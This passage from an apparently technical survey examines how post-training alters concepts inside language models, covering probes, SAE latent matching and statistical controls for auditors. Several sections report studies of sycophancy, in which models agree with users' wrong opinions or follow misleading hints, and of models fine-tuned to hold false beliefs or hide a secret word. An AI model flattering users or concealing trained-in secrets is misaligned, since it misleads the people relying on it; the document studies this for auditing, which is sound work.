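The last column shows the results of copying the tuned model's activations on the statement into the base model at whichever layer worked best. For OLMo 2 and Apertus, the tuned model was the supervised fine-tuned version. The Gemma results need cautious interpretation because the Gemma base models gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of less than one third.

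In OLMo 2, most of the repair appeared first in the statement itself, even when the statement came before the question. Fine-tuning had therefore improved the answers mostly by changing how the model represents a negated sentence, and the base model's upper layers could use the new representation. In Apertus, the repair appeared mainly in the tokens after the statement, so fine-tuning had improved the answers mostly by changing the readout.

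Probes scored perfectly in both versions of OLMo 2, so they did not reveal the change. Probes trained on plain statements and then applied to negated ones were more sensitive. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, they ranked the negated statements backwards (d′ of −1.28 and −1.43), as if they detected whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, they ranked these statements correctly (0.69 and 3.05). Auditors who use probes should therefore test whether a probe still works on a different kind of input, as well as whether a newly trained one succeeds.

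Laubrock also deliberately changed a readout by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 correctly labelled judgements of whether a person or an AI wrote a news article. The model's sensitivity (d′) on the newspaper segments reached 2.18, compared with −0.06 when the added labels were random. Probes for the texts themselves hardly changed. On chats, training on the correct labels made the answers worse than chance, with a d′ of −0.58.

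Fine-tuning seems to have connected the model's answer to a signal that the base model already represented, including on texts where the signal was misleading. A probe for AI-written news, fitted on the base model before this training, ranked the chats backwards, as the fine-tuned model did. Across the 300 chats, the probe's scores correlated at 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's answers, but only at 0.04 with those of the model trained on random labels. The scores of a classifier based on word frequencies had a correlation of 0.32 with the fine-tuned model's answers. This is strong evidence for a repurposed readout, although it comes from one model and the signal may combine several concepts.

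### Attention heads behind sycophancy

Researchers can also compare the attention heads that carry a concept from one part of the prompt to another. An attention head is a part of a layer that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head keeps its position in the model after post-training, so heads are easier to match between the base and post-trained models than latents are.

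In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that make a model agree with a user's wrong opinion. They ran multiple-choice questions with and without a stated opinion, then took one head's output from the run without the opinion and substituted it into the run with the opinion. The effect is 0 if this doesn't change the model's preference for the wrong answer and 1 if it fully restores the preference from the run without the opinion.

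Two groups of attention heads mattered, early ones that carried the user's opinion and later ones that retrieved the answer. Both groups already existed in Llama-3.1-8B before instruction tuning.

| Heads | Among the ten strongest in both models | Average effect, base model | Average effect, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the opinion | 7 | 0.051 | 0.116 |
| Retrieve the answer | 9 | 0.117 | 0.118 |

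Post-training roughly doubled the effect of the strongest opinion heads and left answer retrieval almost unchanged. Part of the doubling may come from choosing the heads that were strongest in the tuned model. But across all early heads, the regression slope was 1.33 with a correlation of 0.68, so the spread of effects also about doubled (1.33 / 0.68 ≈ 1.96). The prompts had matching wording, though only the tuned model received a chat template. The change looks like amplification, since the same heads carry the same kind of information to the same kind of result.

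Gupta and colleagues found much the same for four kinds of misleading hint, including a user's guess and a fake earlier answer from the model. In three of the five models tested, replacing the outputs of eight attention heads with their outputs from a run without the hint reversed 69–92% of the changed answers, compared with at most 8% for random heads. A head's query weights help determine which tokens it reads, and its output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. Copying both sets of weights for these eight heads from the base model into the post-trained model hardly changed how often it followed the hints, so those weights don't account for the difference between the models.

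Assistant training changed when the model used the heads. Fine-tuning the Llama base model on about 200 general assistant examples, none with misleading hints, made it cave in chat format as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Placing eight ordinary chat turns before the question, with no training, raised the base model's caving from 22% to 69% on questions where a tuned model caves. Adding the average difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations at a single layer also raised the base model's caving to the fine-tuned model's level, although the base model then answered fewer questions correctly without hints. The base model's later layers could therefore already produce the behaviour, and assistant training extended it to the chat format.

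The final reinforcement learning stage then strengthened the hints' effect on the answer in 12 of 13 comparisons of a model before and after that stage. To test the cause, Gupta and colleagues ran each version with the other's attention patterns, which set how much each head draws from each earlier token. Swapping the patterns in six middle layers, just below the heads that read the hinted answer, moved the effect of a suggested answer 61–73% of the way to the other version's level.

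In Tulu, one of the two models, some random sets of layers at first moved it about as far, but these sets turned out to include a layer with one of the important heads. New random sets without the relevant layers moved it by less than 30%. Much of the change was therefore in the attention of layers below the heads that read the hint, and an auditor who compared only those heads would have missed that part.

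## Measuring false alarms and misses

A method for detecting change can report a change that didn't happen (a false alarm) or fail to report one that did (a miss). *Outta Control* (Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall, 2017) showed how common false alarms can be in research on changes in word meaning. A standard method reported change even in texts assembled so that no word could have changed its meaning.

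### Change in shuffled texts

They sampled 10 million five-word fragments of English fiction from Google Books for each year from 1900 to 1999 and grouped them by decade. As a control, they shuffled the fragments across the decades, as in the later test of Temporal Referencing. They learned word vectors for each decade, aligned them with Procrustes and measured how far each word moved from one decade to the next. Words moved less in the shuffled texts than in the real ones, as expected, but the distances were still clearly above zero.

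Hamilton and colleagues had earlier found that rare words change faster than common ones. Measured change correlated with word frequency at −0.748 in the real texts and −0.747 in the shuffled texts. In a regression that allowed for differences between individual words, frequency explained 67% of the variance in the real texts and 56% in the shuffled ones. Most of the apparent effect of frequency would therefore have appeared even if no word had changed.

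This weakened three proposed laws of semantic change:

- The law of conformity holds that frequent words change more slowly. Its effect shrank to the gap between 67% and 56%.
- The law of innovation holds that words with many senses change faster. But words with many senses also tend to be frequent, and the two properties together explained 68% of the variance in the real texts and 60% in the shuffled ones.
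- The law of prototypicality, which Dubossarsky had helped to propose, holds that typical members of a category change less (a robin is a more typical bird than a parrot). Together with frequency, typicality explained 65% against 60%.

The size of the false effect depended on how the researchers processed the texts. In another control, they drew 30 samples from 1999 alone. Apparent change correlated with word frequency at −0.915 for vectors of raw word counts, but only at −0.295 for association scores, which adjust for how common each word is. Compressing those scores to 300 dimensions brought the correlation back to −0.793, because compression distorted rare words more. A control for models should therefore go through every step of the analysis, including the SAE.

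Some of the frequency effect seems to be real. In *Word Embeddings*, Rettenmeier (2020) used American texts from 20 decades and, as a control, the same texts split at random into 20 batches. Rettenmeier trained three kinds of word vectors 32 times on each decade, then aligned and averaged the runs. The table gives the share of variance in the words' change that frequency explained.

| Type of vector | One run, real texts | One run, control | 32 runs, real texts | 32 runs, control |
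|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 30% | 7% | 31% | 0% |
| GloVe | 61% | 45% | 62% | 25% |
| fastText | 20% | 11% | 35% | 8% |

After averaging, the gap between real texts and control was 27 to 37 percentage points. This is larger than Dubossarsky's 11 points only partly because of averaging, since word2vec already had a gap of 23 points with one run. Rettenmeier counted only words that occurred at least 500 times in both decades, which would also reduce noise. Averaging removes the randomness of training but not the noise from having limited text, which may be why frequency still explained 25% in GloVe's control.

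### Why rare concepts seem to move

A short calculation shows where the false effect comes from. Suppose a concept has the same true direction v in two models, and we estimate it in each model by averaging n samples, such as its activations on n tokens. Each sample is v plus random noise, and the expected squared length of the noise is s times that of v. Averaging n independent samples divides the squared length of the noise by n. The two estimates are then

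x = v + e and y = v + e′, with ‖e‖² ≈ ‖e′‖² ≈ s‖v‖²/n.

In a space with many dimensions, independent noise vectors are nearly at right angles to v and to each other, so x·y is about ‖v‖². But the noise makes both estimates longer, so that ‖x‖² and ‖y‖² are each about ‖v‖²(1 + s/n). Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

cos(x, y) ≈ 1 / (1 + s/n).

With s = 100, an unchanged concept has a cosine of 0.99 with 10,000 samples, 0.91 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 100, the last being an apparent turn of 60°. Dubossarsky and colleagues prove a closely related result, that the expected cosine distance between two independent estimates of length 1 equals their total variance.

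If the two sample sizes differ, the cosine is about 1/√((1 + s/n)(1 + s/n′)). Suppose a concept fires on 100 tokens in the base model and 10,000 in the post-trained model, on the same kind of input in both. The cosine would be about 0.70, so a concept that post-training only amplified would seem to have turned by about 45°.

The formula applies to directions that researchers estimate by averaging, such as the difference-of-means directions used for steering. It also applies roughly to a latent's neighbours when researchers define them as the latents that fire alongside it. Decoder vectors in a frozen dictionary can't change, but firing counts still have sampling error. If a latent's firings are independent, a count of 100 has a typical error of 10%, and a count of 10,000 has a typical error of 1%.

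Running both models on identical text makes false alarms rarer, because much of the noise is then the same in both estimates. But shared noise can also hide a real change. If c is the true cosine and ρ is the correlation between the noise in the two models, then

cos(x, y) ≈ (c + ρs/n) / (1 + s/n).

Let n = s = 100 and ρ = 0.9. An unchanged concept now gets a cosine of 0.95 instead of 0.5, which is much closer to the correct value of 1, but two unrelated directions get 0.45 instead of 0. To avoid this, one can estimate the base direction from half of the texts and the post-trained direction from the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. The noise is then independent again, so the simpler formula applies.

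### Splitting the data and retraining the dictionary

The size of the noise can be measured by comparing a model with itself. Wang did the equivalent for words in London court records, by dividing each period's texts at random into halves, learning vectors from each half and measuring how far each word moved between them. After 20 repetitions, Wang subtracted the average split-half distances a and a′ of the two periods from the distance d between the periods:

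net drift = d − (a + a′)/2.

Dividing the net drift by the average of the two split-half standard deviations gives an effect size. For example, if d is 0.40, the split-half distances are 0.25 and 0.15, and their standard deviations are 0.04 and 0.06, the net drift is 0.20 and the effect size is 4.

This subtraction removes too much, because each half has only half of the data and is therefore noisier than the whole. With n = s, an unchanged concept has a distance of 0.5 between models but 0.67 between halves, so its net drift is −0.17. Psychologists correct for unreliable tests in a way that avoids this. If the halves have a cosine of c, an estimate from all of the data has a reliability of

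r = 2c / (1 + c),

and the corrected cosine between the models is the observed one divided by √(rr′). In the example, c is 1/3, so r is 0.5 for both models, and an observed cosine of 0.5 becomes 0.5/0.5 = 1. That is correct, since the concept hasn't changed. The correction needs independent noise in the two models, and it becomes erratic when r is small, so very rare concepts may simply need more text. Split halves with this correction are a proposal for comparing a base model with its post-trained version.

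Training a separate SAE on each of two models can produce false alarms, because SAEs can learn different latents even when trained on the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one layer's feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, varying only the random seed. The SAEs shared only 30% of their latents. SAEs that allow a fixed number of active latents were less stable than those trained with an L1 penalty.

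In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, a small, older model. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if one of that SAE's decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the latent's own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. With dictionaries like these, an auditor who trained one SAE per model would count about a quarter of the latents as lost and a quarter as added, even if post-training had changed nothing.

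Most latents reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. Those that reappeared in at least 95% of the SAEs fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and those that reappeared in at most 5% fired on 0.18%. The unstable latents often responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. But they weren't pure noise, because as a group they spanned much the same subspace in every SAE, though each SAE divided it among its latents differently. So before an auditor reports that one latent has disappeared, it is worth checking whether a group of latents in the other dictionary covers its direction.

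Post-training also varies between runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* used one fixed dictionary to compare the latents that changed most under two reinforcement learning algorithms. The Jaccard overlap was 0.61 for the latents that weakened most, but only 0.28 for those that strengthened most. A latent for arithmetic operators strengthened in each of three runs, but by 0.81 in one and 0.16 in another. Repeating the post-training is expensive, but it's the only way to tell whether a change is typical of the method or specific to one run.

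### Neutral fine-tuning and matched latents

Any further training changes a model, so an auditor needs to know how much a latent changes when the training is unrelated to the concept. The auditor can estimate this by fine-tuning several copies of the base model on ordinary text and measuring every latent exactly as in the real comparison. A latent's change in the post-trained model counts as evidence only to the extent that it exceeds the latent's changes in these copies.

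The neutral text is hard to choose. The base model already predicts web pages well, so further training on them may hardly change it, making the control too weak. Matching the neutral copies to the post-trained model by the average change in their activations would be fairer than matching them by number of training steps. A second set of copies could train on real conversations with the answers shuffled between requests, which would teach the chat format but not which answer fits which request.

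Both versions are proposals, but researchers have run related controls. Kassem compared identical copies of a model, Duan rounded a model's weights, and Bricken did a run with a model that had never learned the sleeper-agent behaviour. Laubrock's fine-tuning on random labels is closest to the proposals, because it is the only one of these controls that trains the model further.

As another control, one could compare each latent under study with 100 others that fire about as often and as strongly in the base model, and rank its change among theirs. If the latent fires more often after post-training, the comparison latents should be ones whose frequency rose by a similar amount. A change that still stands out is less likely to be mere amplification. But if post-training repurposed many rare latents together, matching would hide some of them, so it makes sense to choose matches from the neutral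 copies as well.

Gerasimov and colleagues used a form of frequency matching for a different purpose, to test whether stable latents matter more to the model. They silenced either a set of stable latents or four times as many unstable ones, so that both interventions removed roughly the same amount of activity. Silencing the stable latents still did much more damage to the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions.

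| Control | Source of false alarms that it measures | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Split halves | Limited text | Words; proposed here for models |
| Retrained dictionaries | Randomness in the SAE | Single models |
| Repeated post-training | Randomness in training and choice of algorithm | Models, with one fixed dictionary |
| Neutral fine-tuning | General disturbance from training | Related controls on models; full version proposed |
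| Frequency-matched latents | Rarity | Models, for testing importance; proposed for testing change |
| Permutation test with correction | Chance differences among many latents | Permutation tests on word studies; proposed here for models |

### Testing thousands of latents at once

If an auditor tests 16,384 unchanged latents and counts every one with a p-value below 0.05 as changed, about 819 will be false alarms. A permutation test with a correction for the number of latents can prevent this.

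The test computes how much a latent changes between the base and post-trained models, then swaps the two models' activations in a random selection of documents and computes the change again. Repeating this many times shows what changes would arise if the two models' activations were interchangeable. The p-value is the share of repetitions with a change at least as large as the real one. Each swap should cover a whole document, because tokens from the same document tend to resemble each other, and swapping them separately would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

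A simple correction divides 0.05 by the number of latents, which gives a threshold of about 0.000003. Reaching such a small p-value takes more than 300,000 permutations. A thousand are enough if one instead records only the largest change among all latents in each permutation, and accepts a latent if its real change exceeds 95% of these maxima. Dividing each latent's change by its expected noise first keeps a few noisy latents from setting the threshold for all the others.

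Even this may be too strict for a search for suspicious changes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows a chosen share q of false alarms among the accepted latents. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and accepts every latent up to the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most kq/m. With q = 0.1 and 16,384 latents, it would accept the first 100 if the hundredth p-value were at most 0.0006. About ten of those 100 might be false alarms, which is acceptable if someone examines each one afterwards.

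A statistically significant change can still be too small to matter. Nearly any training alters nearly every latent a little, so with enough text almost all of them would show a significant change. The permutation test can rule out chance differences between documents, but judging whether a change is large requires comparing it with the neutral copies.

Studies of words show two ways to misread such tests. In Wang's court records, "justice" moved further than at least 98% of common words over the longest spans. But when Wang shuffled the texts across time periods, the p-values for the words under study ranged from 0.18 to 1.00, and "justice" was only about 1.3 to 1.5 standard deviations above the shuffled average. A word can rank near the top without clearly exceeding the noise. Wang treats the shuffle test as a conservative check, and with only a few periods to shuffle, it may have had little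 power to detect real change.

The other mistake is to test the best result of a search as if it were the only one tried. Zhou, Tahmasebi and Dubossarsky (2023), in *The Finer They Get*, tried every combination of 14 fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT as detectors of semantic change. The best combination correlated at 0.723 with human rankings, compared with 0.706 for BERT alone. In 100,000 runs with random scores in place of the fine-tuned models' scores, fewer than 2 in 1,000 did better. But each random run stood for a single combination, while the reported result was the best of more than 16,000. A stricter test would repeat the whole search on random scores and compare the best results. An auditor who searches several layers, texts and measures and reports the most striking latent should test it the same way.

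### The offset that narrow fine-tuning leaves

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can produce a false alarm that more text won't remove. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models trained to believe false facts, give bad advice, love cats or hide a secret word. They ran random web text through each model before and after training and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. The average pointed towards the training subject, although the text was unrelated. In a model trained on false facts about baking, for example, it pointed towards words such as "culinary".

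The traces were strong enough to reveal what the models had learned. An AI agent that had access to the traces and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent without the traces, even with 50 questions.

A constant offset like this can make an old concept appear to fire everywhere. Suppose the danger latent fires at 5, 4 and 3 on three of eight texts, and fine-tuning adds 2 units of danger to every activation. The latent now fires on all eight texts, including a soup recipe and a football result. Its mean rises from 1.5 to 3.5, and the overlap between the texts it fires on before and after fine-tuning is only 3/8. The correlation between its activations in the two models is still 1, which is a sign that training only shifted them. An auditor who looked only at the mean and the overlap could easily conclude that danger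 had acquired five new contexts.

To check for an offset, one can measure the average difference between the two models' activations on unrelated text, subtract it from the fine-tuned model's activations and encode them again. If the latent no longer activates in the new contexts, it hasn't learned to recognise a new kind of input. It's best to report the results with and without the subtraction, because the offset is a real change that affects behaviour. Steering with it produced text similar to the fine-tuning data. When Minder, Dumas and colleagues replaced this component of the activations with the original model's, three fine-tuned models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text. They suspect that the offset is a form of overfitting to data on a single subject.

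Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the offset. Adding one web text for every ten training documents made a large difference, and with two web texts per document, steering with the offset had almost no effect. But the mixing sometimes made models learn the false facts less well, especially a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace of this kind. Methods that succeed on narrowly trained models, such as the models Kassem and colleagues used to test their crosscoder, may therefore do worse on real post-training.

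### Human judgements of changed words

A method that never reports change would pass every control for false alarms. To measure how much a method misses, researchers also need cases where they know something changed.

The standard test cases for words come from *SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues, 2020), a competition in which 33 teams tried to detect semantic change in English, German, Latin and Swedish. The organisers chose words that dictionaries listed as having changed meaning. They paired each with a stable word of the same part of speech whose frequency had followed a similar pattern over time, so that a method couldn't succeed by using frequency alone. For English, German and Swedish, they took up to 100 uses of each word from each period, and native speakers rated how closely pairs of uses were related in meaning. An algorithm then grouped the uses into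 senses. Researchers still use this data set, for example in *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* (2026).

The competition had two tasks, which were to decide whether a word had gained or lost a sense and to rank words by how much the proportions of their senses had changed. The German word "Eintagsfliege" (a mayfly, or something short-lived) shows the difference. One of its two main senses rose from 12 uses in the earlier sample to 85 in the later one, while the other fell from 45 to 6. It scored 0.66 on a scale of change from 0 to 1, although it had neither gained nor lost a sense. The Swedish word "ledning" did gain a sense, which accounted for 14 of its 72 later uses, but it scored only 0.34.

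The best system was right about 68.7% of the words, averaged over the languages, compared with 57.6% for always answering "no change". The best ranking had a correlation of 0.527 with the human ranking. The systems' positions on the two tasks were only weakly correlated, at 0.22. Some systems' change scores correlated with word frequency at more than 0.8, even though the organisers had balanced the words for frequency.

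The same distinction applies to concepts. A latent may fire on user requests more often than before, or for the first time, and a single distance doesn't distinguish the two. An auditor could borrow the competition's procedure by sampling 100 tokens on which a latent fires in each model and asking judges, who don't know which model each token came from, to group the contexts. For large samples, Schlechtweg and colleagues counted a sense as gained if it appeared at most twice in the earlier sample and at least five times in the later one. If a kind of context makes up 3% of a latent's firings in both models, an auditor using this rule will still, by chance, count it as gained about 8% of the time and as lost equally often.

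The competition needed about 100,000 human judgements to cover 156 words. They took 1,000 hours and cost roughly €20,000. A language model could judge latents more cheaply, but someone would first have to compare its judgements with people's.

### Changes that researchers create

Researchers can also create a change and see whether a method finds it. For the synthetic test in *Time-Out*, Dubossarsky and colleagues divided modern American texts at random into seven artificial periods. They then gave 356 words a new sense by taking sentences that contained another word and replacing that word with the target word. For example, they replaced "horde" with "shoulders". They added these altered sentences a quarter at a time, until the old and new senses were equally common.

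Methods missed more of the changes when the new sense was close to the old one. Temporal Referencing recognised 91% of the words with an unrelated new sense and 78% of those with a related one. Guessing would have scored about 67% in this test, so the method did only moderately well on related senses. Post-training may often extend a concept to a related kind of input, such as from warnings about danger to dangerous requests. These cases will probably be the hardest to detect in models too.

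The measured change was also largest when the new sense first appeared, and it shrank with each later step. This follows from the design, in which the new sense's share of all uses rose from 0 to 20%, then to 33%, 43% and 50%. A concept that changes gradually during post-training could show the same pattern. Comparing each checkpoint with the base model would catch later growth that comparing it only with the previous checkpoint could miss.

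*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* announces a synthetic benchmark for models, with features known by construction, to test whether reinforcement learning can create new ones. The paper reports no results from it, so it is still unknown how often Fixed-SAE Track misses an added concept. The paper's random controls don't measure this either. For example, setting random groups of latents to zero hardly affected the model's arithmetic, which is evidence that the arithmetic latents matter, but not that the method can detect new concepts. Artificial activations, like those in the crosscoder studies, contain known concepts, but they can't be used to test a readout.

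### Planting one repurposed and one added concept

A better test would plant both kinds of change in a real language model. One proposal is to use three copies of the same base model, repurposing a concept in the first, adding a concept to the second and giving the third neutral fine-tuning.

For the repurposed concept, one could choose a direction that the base model uses for weather reports and make it active on questions about train times. Training the model to answer those questions differently wouldn't be enough, because it might do so without using the weather concept. (The experiment with "blue" and "green" left the model this freedom.) A second term in the training loss can specify the mechanism:

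loss = prediction error + μ Σₜ (aₜ − a*)².

Here aₜ is the strength of the weather direction on token t of a question about trains, a* is its usual strength in weather reports, and μ is the term's weight. The researchers would train only the layers up to the one where they measure aₜ and freeze the layers above it. The frozen layers would respond to the weather direction as before, so the planted change would affect only the firing pattern. The researchers could instead plant a changed readout by freezing the lower layers and training the upper ones.

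For the added concept, the researchers could invent 400 words, assign them at random to two groups, and train the model to end its answer with a particular phrase whenever a word from one group appears. The base model can't represent a random grouping it has never seen, but the trained model might learn it by attaching the words to an old concept, which would be repurposing. To prevent this, the loss could push activations on words from one group along a direction in which the base model's activations hardly vary across a large, diverse collection of text. A probe trained on half the words should then classify the other half correctly in the trained model, but not in the base model. If it does, the trained model represents the group itself and hasn't just memorised 400 separate words.

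All three copies should also train on plenty of ordinary text, to limit the offset from narrow fine-tuning. The two planted concepts should occur equally often in the test text, because the rarer one would otherwise be harder to find. Varying the planted strength in steps of 25%, as in the word experiment, would show how small a change each method can detect.

The people looking for the planted concepts shouldn't know which copy is which, and they should use dictionaries that played no part in the planting. For each method, they would record whether it found the concept and whether it correctly classified the concept as repurposed or new. A frozen base dictionary might describe the added concept as old latents firing on new words, and a crosscoder might split the weather concept into twin latents. The neutral copy shows how many other latents each method flags. With a false-alarm rate of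 1%, a dictionary of 16,384 latents would produce about 164 false alarms per copy, so the planted concept's rank among the flagged latents also matters.

One success would prove little, so the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with different concepts. If a method found 18 of 20 planted concepts, its true detection rate could still be between about 68% and 99%. Planted concepts will probably also be stronger and more uniform than those that arise in ordinary post-training, in which case a method would miss a larger share of real changes than of planted ones.

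## Reaching a verdict when the measurements disagree

A latent's direction, firing and effect can change independently, so an auditor who measures all three will often get results that point to different outcomes. The auditor can then ask four questions in a fixed order, and will either reach a verdict or conclude that the evidence is insufficient.

### Four questions in order

1. Do both models represent the concept? A latent with coherent examples in the base model's own dictionary is good evidence that the base model does. So is a direction computed from the base model that works when added to the post-trained one. Calling a concept absent takes much more. The search has to cover other layers, earlier tokens, varied text and latents with nearly the same direction, and the method should be able to find a planted concept of similar strength.
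2. Is the change larger than in the control? Copies of the base model with neutral fine-tuning provide the comparison, which should cover effects as well as firing. Otherwise a concept whose readout alone has changed will pass as unchanged.
3. Does the concept fire on a new kind of input? To find out, the auditor subtracts any constant offset and reads the texts where the latent fires in only one model.
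4. Does it have a new effect? This requires steering both models at matched doses, with random vectors of the same length for comparison.

The question of presence comes first because a frozen dictionary can approximate a new concept with an old latent. The answers to the later questions would then be about the wrong concept.

| In the base model? | In the post-trained model? | Change beyond the control? | New kind of input? | New effect? | Verdict |
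|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | – | – | Unchanged, if the tests could have detected a change that matters; otherwise undecided |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Amplified if it fires more; unchanged if only its direction has turned |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Repurposed (firing pattern) |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Repurposed (readout) |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Repurposed (both) |
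| No, after a wide search | Yes | Yes | – | – | Added |
| Yes | No, after a wide search | Yes | – | – | Lost |
| Unclear | Yes | Yes | – | – | Undecided between added and the other outcomes |

We can sometimes reach a verdict even when one result is unclear. If both models represent a concept, and it clearly fires on a new kind of input after post-training, then post-training has repurposed it, whatever the steering test shows. If the concept fires on the same inputs as before but its effect is unclear, we can't tell whether post-training has amplified or repurposed it.

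### An invented case

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose latent M in a base model fires on teachers' grades and comments on pupils' work. After post-training, M also fires when users ask for feedback on a draft, and the model often opens its answers with praise. An auditor runs both models on the same two million tokens of web text and conversations, and counts M's firings with a frozen base SAE. The auditor also fine-tunes a copy of the SAE on each model to see whether M's direction has changed. For the steering test, each model answers 200 requests for feedback per condition.

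| Measurement | Base model | Post-trained model | Three neutral copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with M's original decoder vector | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Firings on school marking | 900 | 880 | 870–910 |
| Firings on requests for feedback | 20 | 640 | 18–27 |
| Other firings | 80 | 80 | 75–90 |
| Answers opening with praise, random vector added | 5% | 25% | 4–6% |
| Answers opening with praise, M added | 5% | 61% | 4–7% |

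M's firings have changed in a way that measuring only the decoder vector would miss. Requests for feedback have gone from 2% of M's firings to 40%, far outside the range of the neutral copies. Of the 650 tokens on which M fires only in the post-trained model, 625 are in such requests.

The effect of adding M has also changed. In the post-trained model, it produces 36 percentage points more praise than adding a random vector (95% confidence interval 26 to 46), but in the base model it makes no difference. The base model is capable of praise, since it opens 40% of its answers with praise when its prompt includes three worked examples.

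The auditor also has to check that M is the same concept in both models. A pooled dictionary has a single latent for school marking, and this latent fires on 590 of the 625 new tokens. The auditor concludes that post-training repurposed M, changing both its firing pattern and its readout.

Suppose instead that the pooled dictionary assigns those 590 tokens to a separate latent N, which never fires in the base model and whose direction has a cosine of 0.45 with M's. Every number in the table stays the same, but the frozen SAE lacks N, so M may have fired in its place. The steering result is also no longer good evidence about M, because each unit of M adds 0.45 units along N, and N may be causing the praise.

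The verdict is undecided until the auditor has searched the base model for N. If a wide search finds nothing, post-training added N. If N fires on flattery when the base model reads old novels, post-training repurposed N. To test whether M has any effect of its own, the auditor can subtract the part of M's vector that lies along N, restore the vector's original length and steer with it again. If praise falls to 25%, the level with a random vector, the effect came from N.

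The original verdict that M was repurposed would have held if only the firing results or only the steering results had been different. If M had caused just as much praise in the base model, it would still count as repurposed because of its new inputs. Its new effect would be enough to make it repurposed even if the 625 new tokens had all been about school marking. M would count as amplified only if both conditions were true.

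### What counts as one concept

The procedure assumes that the auditor knows which latents stand for the same concept. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three ways of deciding this: by decoder vectors, by firing and by effects on the output. They measure the similarity in firing between latents j and k as

s = E[fⱼfₖ] / √(E[fⱼ²] · E[fₖ²]),

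where f is a latent's firing strength and E is the average over inputs. They prove that two latents can have identical decoder vectors and never fire together, or always fire together and have decoder vectors at right angles, even if both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly.

Suvorikova and colleagues measure causal similarity by comparing how the output changes when each latent is removed on the same inputs. If the later layers are linear, this similarity equals s times the cosine between the two latents' effects. Latents that never fire together therefore have a causal similarity of zero, even if they have the same effect when they fire. The paper compares dictionaries for a single model, but the same problem arises with crosscoder twins, such as the danger latents that fire on news in the base model and on user requests in the chat model. These count as one repurposed concept if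 judged by their directions, but as a loss and an addition if judged by firing or causal similarity.

To distinguish a repurposed concept from a new one, I think we should use direction and effect per unit to decide whether the concept is the same, and its firing pattern to decide whether its use has changed. If a concept had to keep its firing pattern to remain the same, post-training could never repurpose it by changing which inputs activate it.

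Dictionary size makes it harder to judge whether two latents represent the same concept. Suppose a larger dictionary splits one latent into four that divide its activity equally, each firing on a different quarter of its inputs. The formula gives each part a similarity of √(1/4) = 0.5 to the original. An auditor who required 0.7 for a match would report one concept lost and four added, although the four together do exactly what the original did.

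A partial match can also be stronger in one direction than in the other. Suvorikova and colleagues compared two SAEs trained on the same small story-writing model and found a pair of latents that both fired on "mom", "dad" and "my". They divided each latent's activity among its counterparts in the other SAE and matched 98.75% of the first latent's activity to the second, but this matched activity made up only 54.76% of the second latent's total. Reporting only that the two latents "match" would hide this difference.

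*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) shows how much dictionary size can matter. It compares SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, trained on the same layer of GPT-2. In the larger SAE, 657 latents (43%) had no close match in the smaller one. One of these, a latent for "make sure", had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its nearest counterparts. If the two SAEs had been trained on different models, those 657 latents could easily have been mistaken for concepts added by post-training.

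SAE stitching could be adapted into a check, though this use of it is only a proposal. Stitching inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one to see whether reconstruction improves, which would mean that the smaller SAE had missed something. An auditor could insert an apparently new latent into the base model's dictionary and run the expanded dictionary on the base model's activations. If the reconstruction error falls, the base model probably already had some of that information and its dictionary missed it.

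Larger dictionaries also merge concepts. With three colours and three shapes, an SAE can describe every object using six latents, two at a time. With nine latents, it can give each combination, such as "blue square", its own latent, so that only one has to fire per object. Training favours this because fewer latents are active. When Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a large one, a latent for Einstein broke down into parts such as scientist, Germany and famous person. On average, about four parts were active per latent, and together they explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors.

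A latent for "dangerous request" that appears only after post-training could therefore be a combination of two old concepts that now fire together more often. To test whether the model represents the combination separately, one could average the activations on four kinds of text and compute

d = m(dangerous request) − m(harmless request) − m(danger, no request) + m(neither).

If the two concepts add up, d is zero. If d is well above the noise only in the post-trained model, that model represents something extra when danger and a request occur together. I would call this extra something an addition if it points in a direction that a wide search can't find in the base model. If d is zero but later layers now respond to the two concepts together, their readout has changed, and both concepts have been repurposed. This test is also a proposal, and it needs texts that match closely in other respects.

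Mixed latents cause a different error. Suppose an SAE has merged two unrelated concepts into one latent, which fires 900 times on school marking and 100 times on wine tasting notes. If post-training makes the wine concept fire ten times as often on the same kind of text, wine's share of the latent's firings rises from 10% to 53%. One concept is unchanged and the other is amplified, but the latent seems to have moved to a new kind of input. Grouping the contexts first and then asking the four questions about each group avoids this error.

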